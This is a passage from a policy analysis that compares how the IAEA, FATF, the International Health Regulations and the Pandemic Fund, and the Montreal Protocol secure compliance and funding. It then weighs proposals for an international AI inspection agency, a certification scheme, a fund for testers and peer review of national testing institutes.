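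The agency relies on voluntary contributions to fill such gaps. Its regular budget provides only 58% of the €759 million it plans to have in 2026. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, former officials John Carlson and John Tilemann warn that this reliance gives donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A government can vote to freeze the regular budget and then pay extra for the programmes it cares about.

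Members also pay late. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and Carlson and Tilemann describe their delays as bullying. In June 2026 the agency's head said it could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The only penalty is losing the right to vote, which applies after more than two years in arrears, so a member that pays a year late faces no penalty. The agency's staff have proposed raising its cash reserve to about €37 million, enough to cover one month of the regular budget.

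Inspectors also need access, which a bigger budget can't guarantee. They had to leave Iran after the bombing of its nuclear facilities in June 2025. They have since inspected the Bushehr power plant, but in September 2026 they were still waiting to return to other sites.

### Public lists against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) doesn't pay countries to comply. It publishes 40 Recommendations on the laws and institutions countries should have to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, and officials from other countries review how well each country follows them. FATF then publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks tend to check payments to and from listed countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

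The reviews separately rate whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, and said that their laws now gave the authorities a firm basis for following criminals' money. The findings on effectiveness were much worse. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the report found that the 120 countries assessed had largely treated the changes as a "check the box" exercise.

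A reviewer can confirm in an afternoon that a country requires banks to report suspicious payments. It takes much longer to find out whether anyone reads the reports, investigates them and prosecutes criminals, so a minister who wants to stay off FATF's list has more reason to pass the law than to pay investigators. FATF's approach can get reluctant governments to legislate, but it is much weaker at preventing decoupling, in which the laws exist but don't work in practice.

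Listing countries that fall short can also punish a lack of money as if it were a lack of will. A rich country that protects dishonest banks and a poor one that can't afford investigators may both get low ratings, and listing the poor one makes it poorer. The Montreal Protocol handles this better because it offers money before it threatens trade restrictions.

### Health rules and the Pandemic Fund

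The International Health Regulations legally require nearly every country to build capacities such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff, but don't guarantee the money to do it. Countries assess themselves every year and can volunteer for a fuller evaluation by outside experts.

The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk Prevention Preparedness and Response* (2026) reports that reviews of pandemic preparedness monitoring have found a lack of transparency and accountability, and few incentives to comply, "with little financing or follow-up to improve systems". A country whose shortage of laboratories is publicly recorded, for example, has often received little help to fix it.

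Before the Pandemic Fund existed, countries had some financial help with epidemic preparedness, but no dedicated source of grants for it. PreventionWeb's *Ahead of the crisis* summarises an independent evaluation of more than $20 billion in World Bank Group support for preparedness in 145 countries between 1991 and 2024. The evaluation found progress in laboratories, surveillance and the health workforce, but limited integration of work on human and animal health.

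The Pandemic Fund had 67 projects across 128 countries by March 2026 and planned a new funding round for the countries at highest risk, according to its *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026). The Fund puts the total value of its projects at $11.5 billion. Only $1.4 billion of this comes from its own grants, about $11 million per country. International partners account for $6.1 billion and the countries themselves for $4 billion. The Fund says that its grants mobilised this other funding, and that the first two rounds strengthened over 12,000 health facilities.

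These are the Fund's own figures, and they don't show how much the partners and governments would have spent without it. A development bank that already planned to lend a country $50 million for laboratories could count the loan as co-financing. "Strengthened" can also mean anything from a new laboratory to better software.

The checks have improved less than the funding. Amendments to the regulations meant to strengthen national capacities took effect in September 2025 (DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*). But in its *Report 2026* (2026), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board still calls for independent monitoring and finds that outbreaks are doing more damage and that countries are less able to recover. The board is due to close. Governments that lacked money can now apply for grants, but those that prefer to spend their own money on other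 things still face little pressure.

### What changes when the subject is AI

All four arrangements deal mainly with governments. Frontier AI has perhaps ten large developers, which makes inspection cheap. If an international agency assigned 20 inspectors to each developer at the $4,000 a week assumed earlier, their pay would cost about $42 million a year, less than a tenth of the IAEA's regular budget. Computing, security and offices would add to this. But with so few developers, each has more bargaining power, and losing access to even two could leave the agency unable to assess many of the best models.

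AI tests also go out of date quickly, and the Montreal Protocol has a useful way of handling change. Its members can tighten limits on gases they already control through "adjustments", which take effect automatically, but they need a full amendment to add new gases. The Kigali Amendment, for example, took more than two years to enter into force, and 173 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it by July 2026. An AI treaty could state the duty to test in its main text and let an expert panel update the list of tests. Governments may be reluctant to sign if they can't predict what the panel will require, so the treaty would probably need to let members object to a new test within a fixed period.

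The ozone fund can compare projects using an agreed unit, kilograms of gas, but AI has no equivalent. The nearest is computing power, which the EU and Illinois both use to decide which models to regulate, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's safety. A fund that paid per test would encourage countries to run many easy tests. It could instead pay for inputs such as testers' salaries and have reviewers check a sample of the work, which is less elegant but harder to game.

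Commercial secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for refrigerants. Scientists found the missing HFC-23 by sampling the air, without needing a factory's permission. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model over the internet, but detecting a dangerous model that a company uses only internally requires access to the company. The IAEA's access to sensitive nuclear plants shows that states sometimes accept intrusive checks, but its inspections don't usually risk revealing one power company's most valuable secrets to another.

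Rivalry between the leading states would affect an AI agency's funding as well as its inspections. Suppose the agency copied the IAEA's scale of contributions, with the United States and China owing 45% of its budget, and held a reserve equal to one month's spending. If both countries withheld payment and everyone else paid in full on 1 January, the agency would run out of money in mid-August. Rival states can still cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they both joined the IAEA during the Cold War. But an AI agency would be safer with a reserve of at least six months' spending, or with several years' contributions paid in advance.

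### Proposals for an AI agency or fund

The best-known proposal is an IAEA for AI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This would address unwillingness to comply, because a developer could no longer skip the checks while its rivals paid for them. The strongest objection is that nuclear inspectors track physical material that is difficult to make, while a thief could copy a finished model onto a few hard drives. Inspectors could monitor the large data centres needed for training, but they would learn less about where a model went afterwards.

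*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which borrows partly from FATF, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they regulate AI. Members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would put real pressure on a medium-sized country but much less on the United States, because members would have to refuse many of the models and chips their own companies rely on. FATF's record suggests that countries would quickly pass the required laws and then enforce them unevenly.

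Camelli and de Mooij propose a roadmap for the UN's Global Dialogue that would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments combined scattered initiatives into one agreement. A common framework would help clarify duties by setting shared risk categories and specifying what developers must disclose. But the pandemic example also supports the main objection to their plan. The health rules already put countries' duties in one binding text, which is more than the Dialogue can produce, and many countries still lacked the money or the incentive to carry them out.

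Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI version of the Multilateral Fund. The nearest equivalent is the Global Fund for AI that Guterres wants. But the Multilateral Fund covers the cost of meeting a specific legal duty under the ozone treaty, and no treaty yet requires developing countries to test AI. Without such a requirement, it is hard to say which costs are incremental.

The closest match would be a treaty that required each government to have important public AI systems tested before use, with a fund to pay the testers. The ozone fund's new contributions for 2027–2029 average $120 million a year. At the salaries assumed earlier, that would pay for five testers in each of about 115 countries. A donor might reasonably object that some governments would have hired the testers anyway, or would move existing staff onto the fund's payroll. Counting each country's testers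 before the first grant would catch the most obvious cases.

Apart from Guterres's $3 billion target, none of these proposals seems to come with a public budget.

### American opposition and the British case

In September 2026, on a trip to the UN General Assembly, British prime minister Andy Burnham argued for a "single set of global principles and standards" on AI. He also wanted UK AISI to play a leading role in regulation and safety, and Britain to act as an honest broker between other countries. Business Standard reported that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

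Burnham's case is strongest on cost, since common standards would make it easier for institutes to share tests instead of repeating them. But governments already have several sets of principles, and another set would help only if it specified the tests, the deadlines and who pays.

Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to some arrangements than to others. An inspection agency can't do much without access to American developers, and a certification scheme would struggle if its members were afraid to refuse American models. But a fund for testers in poorer countries could start without the United States if other donors were willing to pay. Some caution about global rules is reasonable, since a body that needs wide agreement may be slow to drop a bad test.

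Peer review would be cheaper still. Members of the Network could review each other's testing institutes and, as FATF does, assess separately whether the right rules exist and whether they get results. A reviewer might ask whether an institute has a legal mandate and a budget, and whether its findings ever changed or delayed a release. If each review took four people three weeks, it would cost about $48,000 in staff time, or $480,000 for all ten members. The other nine reviews could go ahead even if the United States declined its own.
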